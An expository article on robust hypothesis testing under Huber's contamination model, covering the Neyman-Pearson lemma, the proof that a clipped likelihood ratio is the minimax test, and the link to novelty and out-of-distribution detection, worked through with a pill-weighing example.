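# Robust hypothesis testing under contamination and its use in novelty and out-of-distribution detection

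## Likelihood-ratio tests, contamination and novelty detection

Robust hypothesis testing is a way of choosing between two explanations of a data set when some of the data may be wrong. It became a subject of its own with Peter Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), which worked out how to test one probability distribution against another when a small fraction of the observations can come from anywhere. Novelty detection is a related problem, studied mostly in machine learning, in which examples of ordinary data are used to find items in new data that come from some other source. Researchers who work on classifiers usually call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Both subjects model the data as a mixture of ordinary data and a fraction from elsewhere, but robust testing tries to limit that fraction's effect on the result, while novelty detection tries to identify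 it.

### A test between two known distributions

A pharmacy receives a shipment of pills that comes entirely from producer A or entirely from producer B. The pills look alike, and the pharmacist can only weigh them. Suppose the weights fall into four classes with known probabilities:

| Weight class | Producer A (P0) | Producer B (P1) | Likelihood ratio P1/P0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
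| Medium | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Heavy | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| Very heavy | 2% | 40% | 20 |

P0 is the nominal distribution, which describes ordinary data, and P1 is the alternative. A test is a rule that assigns every possible observation to P0 or P1, sometimes using a random draw. A false alarm (type I error) means deciding for P1 when P0 is true, and a miss (type II error) means deciding for P0 when P1 is true. If the pharmacist weighs a single pill and decides for B whenever it is heavy or very heavy, the false alarm rate is 8% + 2% = 10% and the miss rate is 10% + 20% = 30%. Deciding for B only when the pill is very heavy cuts the false alarm rate to 2% but doubles the miss rate to 60%.

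The last column holds the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under P1 divided by its probability under P0 (for continuous measurements, the ratio of the two densities). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests with a false alarm rate of at most α, the one with the lowest miss rate flags observations whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen to make the false alarm rate exactly α, which may require deciding at random whether to flag observations that fall right on it.

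Flagging a weight class adds its probability under P0 to the false-alarm rate and its probability under P1 to the detection rate, so the ratio is the amount of detection gained per unit of false alarm. The best rule therefore flags classes in descending order of ratio until the false-alarm rate reaches α. With α = 10%, the pharmacist flags the very heavy and the heavy pills and catches 70% of B's. Flagging the very heavy pills and a random 27% of the medium ones gives the same false-alarm rate but catches only 45%.

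For the proof, let d\*(x) be the probability that the ratio test flags x, let d(x) be the same probability for a rival test with no more false alarms, and let λ be the threshold. Where p1(x) exceeds λp0(x), d\*(x) is 1, so d(x) cannot be larger. Where p1(x) is less than λp0(x), d\*(x) is 0, so d(x) cannot be smaller. The product (d\*(x) − d(x)) × (p1(x) − λp0(x)) is therefore never negative. Summing it over all x shows that the ratio test's detection rate exceeds the rival's by at least λ times the difference in their false alarm rates. That difference is not negative, because the rival has no more false alarms, so the rival's detection rate is no higher than the ratio test's.

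The same form of test is also optimal for other goals, as Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain in their survey, *Minimax Robust Detection*. To minimize the overall probability of error when the hypotheses have known prior probabilities, one sets the threshold to the prior probability of P0 divided by that of P1. A pharmacist who gets nine in ten shipments from A would use a threshold of 9, and after weighing one pill would suspect B only if the pill was very heavy.

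With several independent observations, the ratios multiply. Two light pills and one very heavy one give 0.17 × 0.17 × 20, or about 0.56, which is weak evidence for A.

### A fraction of the data from anywhere

Multiplying likelihood ratios also makes the test vulnerable to a single bad reading. Suppose the scale gives exact weights, expressed as standard deviations from A's average, and that the weights of both kinds of pill are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for A and mean 1 for B. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is then exp(x − ½). Ten readings of 0 favor A by about 148 to 1. If the scale sticks once and shows 20, that reading contributes a factor of about 290 million, and the eleven readings together favor B by about two million to one. A reading of 20 is extremely unlikely under either hypothesis, since it is nineteen standard deviations even from B's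 average, but the test does not take this into account. Huber required that a small minority of observations should never override the evidence of the majority in a robust procedure, and the plain likelihood ratio test fails this requirement.

To say what "a small minority" means, Huber replaced each distribution P by a whole neighborhood of distributions of the form

(1 − ε)P + εH.

Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. The contamination level ε is fixed, while H may be any distribution and may differ between the hypotheses. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an equivalent description that is often easier to use. A distribution belongs to the neighborhood of P exactly when it gives every point at least 1 − ε times the probability that P gives it. Contamination can therefore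 add probability at any point but can reduce a point's probability under P by at most a fraction ε.

In the one-pill test with ε = 5%, the worst H under hypothesis A produces only very heavy readings and raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. Under hypothesis B, the worst H produces light readings and raises the miss rate from 30% to 33.5%. A minimax test has the smallest possible worst-case error over both neighborhoods. Huber proved that clipping the likelihood ratio at an upper and a lower bound yields such a test.

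The model assumes that the observations are independent and that H does not depend on how the sample turned out. The number of bad readings therefore varies by chance. Among 100 weighings with ε = 5%, it averages five, with a standard deviation of about two. Because H may itself contain a portion of P, ε is an upper limit, and the same neighborhood includes any smaller amount of contamination. But ε must be small enough to keep the neighborhoods of P0 and P1 from overlapping. If they overlap, some distribution satisfies both hypotheses, and Fauß and colleagues point out that the two are then indistinguishable in the minimax sense.

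The formula does not cover an adversary who inspects the finished sample before deciding what to insert, or one who selectively removes genuine observations. Vallinayagam and colleagues define separate models for both. The formula also does not cover the case where ε is unknown.

### When the fraction is what one is looking for

Change the pharmacist's problem. The shipment certainly comes from A, but somebody may have mixed in counterfeits, and the pharmacist wants to find them. If a share π of the pills is counterfeit and P1 now stands for the weights of counterfeits, the weights in the shipment follow

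(1 − π)P0 + πP1.

This is Huber's mixture with different letters. But in the first problem, the 5% of readings from a sticking scale are a nuisance under both hypotheses. They carry no information about who made the pills, so a good test limits their influence. In the second problem, the 5% are the signal, so limiting their influence would suppress what the method should find. Huber remarked in parentheses that the few observations at odds with the rest might be especially useful to someone who wants to build a better model. The letters ε for the contamination level and π for the novelty share keep the two roles distinct.

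The problems also differ in what is known. Huber's tester knows P0 and P1, and only H is unknown. A novelty detector usually has only data, with no formula for any of the distributions. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) gave this setting its standard form. The learner has a reference sample from P0 and an unlabeled sample from the mixture, but doesn't know P1 or π. As in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the aim is to minimize the miss rate under a limit on false alarms.

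Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, applied the setting to image classifiers. Their unlabeled sample consists of the inputs a classifier receives after deployment, which they call wild data. They describe it with what they call the "Huber contamination model", a name that can easily mislead readers from robust statistics because the contaminating part is what the detector is meant to catch.

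In work on classifiers, novelty has a more specific meaning. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes OOD detection as predicting whether a test image belongs to none of the predefined classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, even if every training photograph was sharp. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature lacked a formal definition and proposes one: a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the nominal distribution has none. This does not guarantee that an errorless detector exists, because the distributions are over pairs of an input and its label. A picture of a car labeled "car" never occurs in a data set of animals, so the pairs cannot overlap. But a detector receives only the picture, and pictures from inside and outside the classes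 can look very much alike.

### FPR95, AUROC and a reversed vocabulary

Most detectors give every input a score and flag those on one side of a threshold, so a single pair of error rates describes performance at only one threshold. Two summary measures are the most common in the OOD literature.

Rozumnyi and colleagues, like most of the work on wild data, use FPR95 to mean the miss rate at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of nominal points. In the two-producer example, with the likelihood ratio as the score, the pharmacist may flag 5% of A's pills, which allows flagging all the very heavy pills and three eighths of the heavy ones. That catches 51% of B's pills, so FPR95 is 49%.

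AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random novel point as more novel than a random nominal point, with ties counting one half. A detector no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. For the pills, the AUROC is 0.86.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive. In hypothesis testing, and in Blanchard and colleagues, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a nominal point that the detector flags. Many OOD papers, including Katz-Samuels and colleagues, treat nominal data as the positive class, so a false positive is a miss, meaning a novel point that the detector accepts. Others keep the older usage. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD examples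 as positive, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. For the pills, that rate is 70%, because the pharmacist must flag every medium, heavy and very heavy pill and half of the light ones to catch 95% of B's. With nominal data as the positive class, the same scores give an FPR95 of 49%.

The choice of positive class varies even within one project. The first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts nominal images as positive, but Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive in its successor. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark built on the same framework, defines OOD samples as positive but measures the false positive rate at the threshold where 95% of the nominal data pass as nominal. Under that definition, the false positive rate would be 5% for every detector, so the reported figure must be the miss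 rate. The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, which stays the same when the two classes are swapped and the score is reversed. In what follows, a "false alarm" is a nominal point flagged as novel, a "miss" is a novel point accepted as nominal, and FPR95 is the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of nominal points.

FPR95 can be high even for strong models. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined photographs in the ImageNet-1k validation set that an earlier relabeling effort had left without a class, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. Every combination of classifier and detector that they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51% on these images. The images are an unusually hard selection, because human checkers had once accepted each one as a member of some ImageNet class.

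### Detection by low nominal density

When only a reference sample is available, the usual approach is to estimate the density of P0 and flag points where it is low. For A's and B's pills this happens to agree with the likelihood ratio, because the classes that are rarest under A have the highest ratios. Blanchard and colleagues show that flagging low values of the nominal density p0 is the same as flagging high values of 1/p0, which is proportional to the likelihood ratio only if p1 is constant wherever nominal data occur. Using a low-density detector therefore means assuming, usually implicitly, that novelties are spread uniformly over the nominal range.

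Counterfeiters have a strong incentive to violate that assumption. Suppose 90% of the counterfeits are of medium weight, 5% light, 3% heavy and 2% very heavy. A detector that flags A's two rarest classes raises false alarms on 10% of genuine pills and catches 5% of the counterfeits, so it does worse than flagging pills at random. A likelihood ratio test with the same false-alarm rate would flag a third of the medium pills and catch 30% of the counterfeits. A low-density detector also flags an extremely rare reading that is equally likely under both hypotheses, even though such a reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so has no effect on a likelihood ratio test.

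*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) injects nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander, and one of its detectors scores each state by the negative logarithm of an estimated density. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.997 when the fault moved the sensor readings abruptly into a new range, but averaged 0.730 over all nine faults. One of the hard cases replaces current readings with readings from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed reading is ordinary in itself, so its density does not reveal the fault. The best of the eight detectors on this fault, which predicts how states should follow from actions, reached only 0.697.

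Hendrycks and colleagues found that density models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, may even assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Those densities are estimates, so part of the error may come from how the models were fitted rather than from the principle of using low density to detect novelty.

With an unlabeled sample, a detector can avoid the uniformity assumption, because the sample contains information about where the novelties lie. How much the detector can gain is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Theorems that take P0, P1 and ε as given, like Huber's, establish exactly which test is best in the worst case, but not whether a real data set fits the model. Theorems about samples drop the known distributions and bound the error of a detector learned from finite data. They typically still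 require independent draws, and their constants are often too loose to predict performance on a given data set. In controlled experiments, the researcher mixes nominal and novel data in a chosen proportion and knows the correct label for nearly every point. This makes it possible to compare methods and vary π, though the ranking may hold only for the data sets chosen. Measured data, where nature or a faulty instrument determines the proportion of novelties, come closest to actual use. They can reveal failures that benchmarks omit, but the true labels are often uncertain and the causes of failures are harder to trace.

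## Huber's proof that a clipped likelihood ratio is the minimax test

Suppose again that up to 5% of the pharmacist's readings may be arbitrary. If the pills are A's, the most misleading reading is "very heavy". If all 5% are "very heavy", the probability of that reading rises from 2% to 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%. If the pills are B's, the most misleading reading is "light", and its probability can rise from 10% to 14.5%. Q0 and Q1 in the table are the resulting distributions.

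| Weight class | Q0 | Q1 | Q1/Q0 | Original ratio P1/P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 57% | 14.5% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 28.5% | 19% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Heavy | 7.6% | 28.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Very heavy | 6.9% | 38% | 5.5 | 20 |

The new ratio equals the old one in the two middle classes and is less extreme in the outer two. A very heavy reading now favors B by only 5.5 to 1, because it may come from a stuck scale. Huber proved that the ordinary likelihood ratio test between two such distributions is the minimax test for the full neighborhoods of P0 and P1, for any number of pills.

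### The least favorable pair

Putting all the false readings into the most misleading class does the most harm only while ε is small. At ε = 10%, very heavy readings would have a probability of 11.8% under Q0 and 36% under Q1, a ratio of 3.1. They would then be weaker evidence for B than heavy readings, whose ratio is 3.75, so moving some of the false readings to the heavy class would do more harm. The worst contamination splits the false readings between the two classes so that both have a ratio of about 3.3.

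The general formula applies the same idea to densities. In the notation of Fauß and colleagues, the least favorable pair is

q0(x) = max{c0 p1(x), (1 − ε)p0(x)}

q1(x) = max{c1 p0(x), (1 − ε)p1(x)}.

Every distribution in the neighborhood of P0 has a density of at least (1 − ε)p0. The density q0 equals this minimum except where p1 is large compared with p0, where it equals a fixed multiple of p1. The density q1 is defined in the same way, with the roles of p0 and p1 exchanged. The requirement that each density integrate to 1 determines the constants c0 and c1.

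It is easier to work with two bounds on the likelihood ratio r(x) = p1(x)/p0(x), an upper bound U = (1 − ε)/c0 and a lower bound L = c1/(1 − ε). The two requirements then become

(1 − ε) [P0(r < U) + P1(r ≥ U)/U] = 1

(1 − ε) [P1(r > L) + L × P0(r ≤ L)] = 1.

Each equation has a single unknown, so a simple numerical search solves it. As long as the neighborhoods do not overlap, L is below 1 and U is above 1. Dividing q1 by q0 gives L where r is at most L, r itself between the bounds, and U where r is at least U. The likelihood ratio of the least favorable pair is therefore the clipped ratio

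s(x) = max{L, min{U, r(x)}}.

Huber called this operation censoring. Later authors often reserve that word for tests that ignore weak evidence, which is nearly the opposite.

The construction requires the densities p0 and p1 and the value of ε. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out that the least favorable pair no longer gives a meaningful test if two finite samples replace the known distributions. The ratio is then infinite at points that occur only in the second sample and zero at points that occur only in the first. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) objects that nobody can estimate ε from data when H is arbitrary.

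### The proof

The proof identifies the distributions that make the clipped test err most often, and then applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to them.

Start with a single observation. Take any distribution Q in the neighborhood of P0 and any number t, and compare how often s exceeds t under Q and under Q0. If t is at least U, s never exceeds it, and if t is below L, s always does. For any t from L up to U, the event s ≤ t is the same as the event r ≤ t. On that event q0 equals (1 − ε)p0, the lowest density that any member of the neighborhood can have. So s ≤ t is at least as probable under Q as under Q0, which means that

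Q(s > t) ≤ Q0(s > t) for every t.

The same reasoning applies to any Q in the neighborhood of P1. Where s exceeds t, r exceeds L, and q1 equals its own minimum (1 − ε)p1. Hence

Q(s > t) ≥ Q1(s > t) for every t.

No distribution in the neighborhood of P0 gives high values of the clipped ratio a greater probability than Q0 does, and none in the neighborhood of P1 gives them a smaller probability than Q1 does. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance.

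This extends to n independent observations by an argument that Vallinayagam and colleagues also use for another kind of contamination. For each observation, we independently draw a uniform random number V between 0 and 1 and take the value of s at quantile V of its distribution under Q and under Q0. Each value has the correct distribution, and by dominance the value for Q0 is at least as large as the value for Q. The product of the values for Q0 is then at least as large as the product for Q, so it exceeds any threshold λ at least as often. The false alarm rate of the clipped test is therefore highest when every observation comes from Q0. By the mirror-image argument, the miss rate is highest when every observation comes from Q1. If the test decides at random when the product equals λ, its false alarm rate is a weighted average of the probabilities that the product is above λ and that it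 is at least λ, and the inequality holds for both.

It remains to compare the clipped test with its rivals. Let "error" stand for any weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, and choose the λ that suits the weights. Then:

worst-case error of a rival
≥ error of the rival under Q0 and Q1
≥ error of the clipped test under Q0 and Q1
= worst-case error of the clipped test.

The first inequality holds because Q0 and Q1 belong to the neighborhoods. The second follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, since s is the likelihood ratio of Q1 to Q0. The equality follows from dominance. The same argument works when the false alarm rate is limited to α. Any other test whose worst-case false alarm rate is at most α also has a false alarm rate of at most α under Q0. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, its miss rate under Q1 is therefore at least that of the clipped test with a false alarm rate of exactly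 α under Q0.

The same pair q0 and q1 works for all sample sizes and thresholds because its construction does not depend on n or λ and the dominance relation holds for every t. Other neighborhoods can lack such a pair. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that for neighborhoods based on divergence measures, theory guarantees only asymptotically minimax solutions.

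The proof also holds when each observation has its own contaminating distribution, because the quantile argument treats the observations one by one. Fauß and colleagues add that dependence between observations cannot raise the worst-case error, provided that the distribution of each observation, given the others, stays within the neighborhood. The argument also covers sequential tests, in which the tester keeps sampling until the product reaches an upper or a lower limit, because raising any factor can only make it more likely that the product reaches the upper limit first.

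In practice the tester still has to find the λ that gives a chosen α. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, remark that Huber did not explain how to do this, and they propose λ = 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The average of s is exactly 1 under Q0, so by dominance it is at most 1 under every distribution in the neighborhood of P0. The product therefore has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, even if the tester checks it after each observation. This threshold is stricter than a test with a fixed sample size needs.

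*Old Bands, New Tracks* (Fauß and Zoubir, 2016) derives Huber's pair without using dominance. For a given weight on misses relative to false alarms, the weighted error of the best single-observation test between two known distributions measures how hard they are to tell apart. A pair that maximizes this error for every weight is least favorable for all sample sizes. Contamination can raise the error by at most ε for false alarms plus the weight times ε for misses, and it raises it by that full amount when all the contamination falls where the test decides wrongly. Huber and Volker Strassen had shown in 1973 that the least favorable pair also minimizes a family of measures of the difference between distributions, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

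### Two normal distributions with 5% contamination

Huber came to the problem through the question of how to test the mean of a contaminated normal distribution. In the example of the sticking scale, P0 and P1 are normal with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is x − ½, and the evidence from several readings adds up. The problem is symmetric about ½, so the bounds on the log ratio are +k and −k for some k. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the equation for the upper bound becomes

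e^(−k) Φ(½ − k) − Φ(−½ − k) = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0526 and the solution is k ≈ 0.95. The clipped test scores a reading x between −0.45 and 1.45 as x − ½, any higher reading as 0.95, and any lower reading as −0.95.

Clipping reduces the contribution of a reading of x = 10 from 9.5 to 0.95. Without clipping, a clean nominal reading contributes −0.5 on average, so the reading of 10 cancels the average contribution of 19 clean readings. With clipping, a clean nominal reading contributes about −0.32 on average, so the reading of 10 cancels only about three.

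The next table gives approximate false alarm rates for 25 readings when the test decides for P1 if the sum is above zero.

| Data under P0 | Plain test | Clipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 clean readings | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 24 clean readings and one of 10 | 30% | 2% |
| Worst case in the 5% neighborhood | 72% | 3.5% |

The 72% is the probability that 25 readings include at least one from the contaminating source. If that source produces large enough values, a single one determines the plain test's result. More data make the plain test worse, because a longer series is more likely to contain a reading from that source. The clipped test's worst-case error falls toward zero as the sample grows.

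All readings above 1.45 harm the clipped test equally, so its false alarm rate is the same whether the false readings lie at 1.5 or at 10. But if they all lay at 10, a different test could recognize and discard them. The false readings must resemble genuine readings from P1 so that no test can do this. Under Q0, half of them lie between 1.45 and 2.3, and 99% are below 4. Fauß and colleagues stress that the most harmful outliers in testing look like ordinary data from the other hypothesis, whereas in estimation they are extreme values.

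### The contamination level at which testing becomes impossible

As ε grows, the clipping limits move closer together. In the normal example, k falls from 1.58 at ε = 1% to 0.62 at 10% and 0.23 at 20%. It reaches zero at the value of ε where the two neighborhoods meet.

To find this level, suppose that some distribution belongs to both neighborhoods. Its density must be at least (1 − ε)p0 and at least (1 − ε)p1 everywhere, and hence at least (1 − ε) times the larger of the two. The larger of the two densities equals p0 plus the amount by which p1 exceeds it, if any. The total of that excess is the total variation distance TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 give to the same event. The larger density therefore integrates to 1 + TV. A shared distribution exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) is at most 1, that is, when

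ε ≥ TV/(1 + TV).

For the two normal distributions, the event whose probability differs most is x > ½, which has a probability of 69.1% under P1 and 30.9% under P0. TV is therefore 0.383, and the neighborhoods meet at a contamination fraction of 0.383/1.383, or about 0.28. The two kinds of pill are easier to tell apart, with a TV of 0.6, and their neighborhoods meet at 0.375. Distributions that never overlap have a TV of 1, and their neighborhoods meet at one half, the highest possible value.

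At the limit, L and U both equal 1, and the clipped ratio no longer depends on the data. Rubio and Víšek, in *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination*, compare the limit with the breakdown point of an estimator, the fraction of contamination beyond which bad data can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The median withstands contamination of nearly one half, while a single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far. Fauß and colleagues point out that the breakdown point is a property of the estimator, whereas the limit for testing is a property of the pair of nominal distributions. No choice of test can raise the limit, but a poor choice can fail at much lower contamination, as the plain likelihood ratio test does in the normal example at any ε above zero once the sample is large.

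A larger sample does not change the contamination limit either, but it makes tests useful at levels closer to the limit. Rubio and Víšek studied contamination levels whose distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and showed how to choose that distance so that the risk of error stays roughly constant. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many observations. In the normal example, keeping both worst-case error rates near 5% takes about 20 observations at ε = 5% and about 1,900 at ε = 25%.

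Close to the limit, almost every reading contributes either +k or −k, so only the number of readings on each side of ½ matters. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2015) describes the robust test at maximum robustness as a sign test. Such a test makes almost no use of the shapes of P0 and P1, which places robust testing between methods that assume a model is exactly right and methods that use no model.

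### Decisions about a single observation

Clipping can make two likelihood ratios equal, but it never reverses their order. For a single observation and a threshold λ between L and U, the clipped ratio exceeds λ exactly when the original ratio does, so the robust test and the ordinary test make the same decisions. The pharmacist who weighs one pill and decides for B if it is heavy or very heavy is already using a minimax test. Its worst-case false alarm rate is the 14.5% calculated earlier, and clipping does not reduce it.

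Clipping can change the decision when the threshold lies outside the clips. At the threshold of 9 from the earlier example, one very heavy pill is enough to suspect B if there is no contamination. With ε = 5%, the clipped ratio of such a pill is only 5.5, so no single pill is enough. Two very heavy pills give 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, and the pharmacist suspects B. Clipping matters mainly when a test combines several observations, because it limits how much each one can contribute to the total.

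Clipping has little benefit for a novelty detector that judges each item separately, and on clean data it makes the detector slightly worse. Suppose nominal data follow N(0,1) and novel data follow N(1,1). A detector that scores points by the plain ratio accepts 95% of nominal points by flagging those above 1.645, and its FPR95 is 74%. The clipped ratio gives all points above 1.45 the same score. These make up 7.3% of nominal data, so to keep accepting 95%, the detector can flag only 68% of the points above 1.45, chosen at random, and its FPR95 rises to 78%. AUROC also falls slightly because points beyond the clips are tied.

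Contamination also limits the false alarm rate that any such detector can guarantee. If a deterministic detector flags at least one possible value, the contaminating source can produce that value every time, which makes the false alarm rate at least ε. A deterministic detector can therefore keep its worst-case rate below ε only by never flagging anything, whatever score and threshold it uses and whether or not the score is clipped.

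Randomization removes the obstacle but makes the test less able to detect P1. In the normal example with ε = 5%, a test that flags every reading above 1.45 has a worst-case false alarm rate of 0.95 × 7.3% + 5%, or about 12%. To reduce this to 5%, the minimax test flags such readings with probability 42%. It then catches only 14% of clean observations from P1, and it fails to flag even a reading of 10 more than half the time. Pooling readings is better where possible. A test that takes two readings and decides for P1 only if both exceed 1.45 has a worst-case false alarm rate of 12% squared, or 1.4%, without randomization.

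Randomization also settles ties. An ordinary likelihood ratio between two continuous distributions rarely equals the threshold exactly, but a clipped ratio takes the values L and U with positive probability. According to Fauß and colleagues, these ties seldom cause trouble for clipped tests, because L and U are usually too extreme to serve as thresholds and summing over many observations smooths the distribution. Ties cause more trouble for the censored tests that arise from some other neighborhoods. In one of their examples, the false alarm rate is about 12.5% or about 50.7%, depending only on how the test decides when the log ratio is exactly zero.

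### Are minimax tests too pessimistic?

Critics object that minimax tests are designed for a worst case that may never occur, and so perform less well under ordinary conditions. Fauß and Zoubir accept part of this criticism for the contamination model. They consider the model too pessimistic because it allows outliers of any kind, but also too optimistic because it assumes that the rest of the data follow the nominal distribution exactly.

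In their survey, Fauß and colleagues say the objection is sometimes justified but just as often results from a misconception. Their main point is that a minimax test's guarantee covers every distribution in the neighborhood, not just one peculiar distribution. They compare the test to a smoke detector, whose sensitivity in the laboratory is irrelevant if it has to work for years in a dusty basement. They also deny that worst cases are far-fetched. The least favorable outliers lie in the same range as clean data, and a defective sensor that fluctuates around a slightly wrong value could produce very similar outliers.

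The sensor example makes near-worst cases plausible but does not establish how common they are. They need not be common to justify clipping if the clipped test performs only slightly worse than the unclipped one on clean data. In the normal example with 25 readings, clipping raises the false alarm rate on clean data from 0.6% to 0.9% but lowers the worst-case rate from 72% to 3.5%.

When ε is close to the limit, the test discards most of the information in the data, which the survey calls over-robustification. It describes long straight segments in the plot of detection rate against false alarm rate as a warning sign. They mean that many operating points require random decisions and that the neighborhoods are probably too large.

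Instead of guarding against every candidate distribution, a tester could try to learn the true one. The survey recommends learning when the uncertainty concerns a few parameters that one can estimate reliably and quickly. Its rule of thumb is that robust tests do better when whole distributions are uncertain. It also warns against relying on methods with only asymptotic guarantees, since real samples are usually far too small for those guarantees to apply.

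Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, show how to make a robust test less pessimistic. They observe that a test designed for the hardest alternative is not designed to exploit an easier one, which delays detection in sequential testing. Their test applies to observations that fall into d categories. The null hypothesis contains every distribution within a given total variation distance of a known one, and the alternative contains all others. Before each observation, the test estimates the alternative from the earlier data and clips the ratio of this estimate to the known distribution, with bounds that keep the ratio's average at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The limit on false alarms, α, therefore holds however poor the estimate is. As α approaches zero, the expected waiting time approaches the shortest that any valid test could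 achieve, even one designed for the true alternative, provided that this alternative gives every category some probability.

This removes the pessimism about the alternative, while clipping still protects against contamination under the null hypothesis. The survey's warning about asymptotic results applies here too. After n observations, learning the alternative may have reduced the accumulated log evidence by up to the logarithm of the binomial coefficient "n + d − 1 choose d − 1". With four categories, as for the pills, and 100 observations, this bound is about 12, while rejecting the null hypothesis at α = 5% takes log evidence of only 3. The actual reduction may be much smaller, but with small samples the bound does not rule out that a fixed minimax test would detect the alternative sooner.

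## Theorems on other hypotheses, other adversaries and a misjudged contamination level

Huber's proof relies on the fact that a single distribution in the contamination neighborhood of P0 gives the clipped test its highest false alarm rate at every threshold. In 1973 Huber and Strassen found a general condition that guarantees such a distribution exists. Later authors have extended the theory to other neighborhoods, some of which have no such distribution.

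### Two-alternating capacities

Take a set of distributions, and let v(E) be the highest probability that any of them gives to an event E. Huber and Strassen called such a function a capacity. It is two-alternating if

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≤ v(E) + v(F)

for every pair of events E and F.

When 5% of the readings of A's pills may be false, the probability of a heavy reading can reach 12.6% and that of a very heavy one 6.9%. The probability of "heavy or very heavy" can reach 14.5%, which is below the sum of 19.5% because the sum counts the 5% of false readings twice. These two events satisfy the condition, as does every other pair.

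For an example of a set that violates it, suppose that producer A mixes the output of two machines in unknown proportions. One machine makes half light and half very heavy pills, and the other makes half medium and half heavy ones. "Light or medium" and "light or heavy" then each have a probability of 50% whatever the proportions. But the probability of "light" can reach 50%, and that of "light, medium or heavy" can reach 100%. These two maxima add up to 150%, which exceeds the permitted 100%. They come from different machines, and no mixture attains both.

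The condition matters because a likelihood ratio test flags more values as its threshold falls, so its flagged regions are nested. If the capacity is two-alternating, a single distribution attains the maximum probability on every region in such a sequence. Huber and Strassen proved that a least favorable pair exists whenever both hypotheses have two-alternating capacities, and that the same pair is least favorable for every sample size.

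The theorem covers contamination and also total variation neighborhoods, in which the probability of every event may differ from its nominal value by up to ε. This amounts to substitution, where the adversary moves a fraction ε of the probability elsewhere. Vallinayagam and colleagues used the theorem to add a model of selective deletion, in which no value may have more than 1 + ε times its nominal probability. An adversary can produce any such distribution by discarding readings according to their value, as long as the discarded fraction is at most ε/(1 + ε). They showed that this model's capacity is two-alternating and derived the least favorable pair explicitly.

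For the pills, the three models at ε = 5% give these bounds on the likelihood ratio:

| Adversary | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 20 |
| Deletes readings | 0.18 | 17.6 |
| Adds readings (Huber's model) | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Substitutes readings | 0.27 | 5.0 |

Deletion barely weakens the evidence from a very heavy pill, because the adversary can remove some of B's very heavy pills but cannot add any to A's. If an outcome is impossible under P0 and too common under P1 to delete completely, the upper bound is infinite, and a single such outcome still rules out P0.

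### Density bands and unequal neighborhoods

A density band sets a lower and an upper limit on the density at each value. If we know from production records that very heavy pills make up 1% to 4% of A's output and 30% to 50% of B's, a very heavy pill favors B by at least 30/4, or 7.5 to 1. Huber's model allows for a scale that sticks at one exact value, but for continuous measurements a finite upper limit on the density rules this out.

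The bands include Huber's model, which has no upper limits and sets the lower ones to (1 − ε) times the nominal densities, and the deletion model, which has no lower limits and sets the upper ones to (1 + ε) times the nominal densities. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, it was long unclear whether general bands meet Huber and Strassen's condition. The paper instead analyzes how tests behave as the sample grows.

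For two known distributions, the error of the best test shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where n is the number of observations and ρ is the smallest value, over all u between 0 and 1, of

D(u) = ∫ p1(x)^u p0(x)^(1−u) dx.

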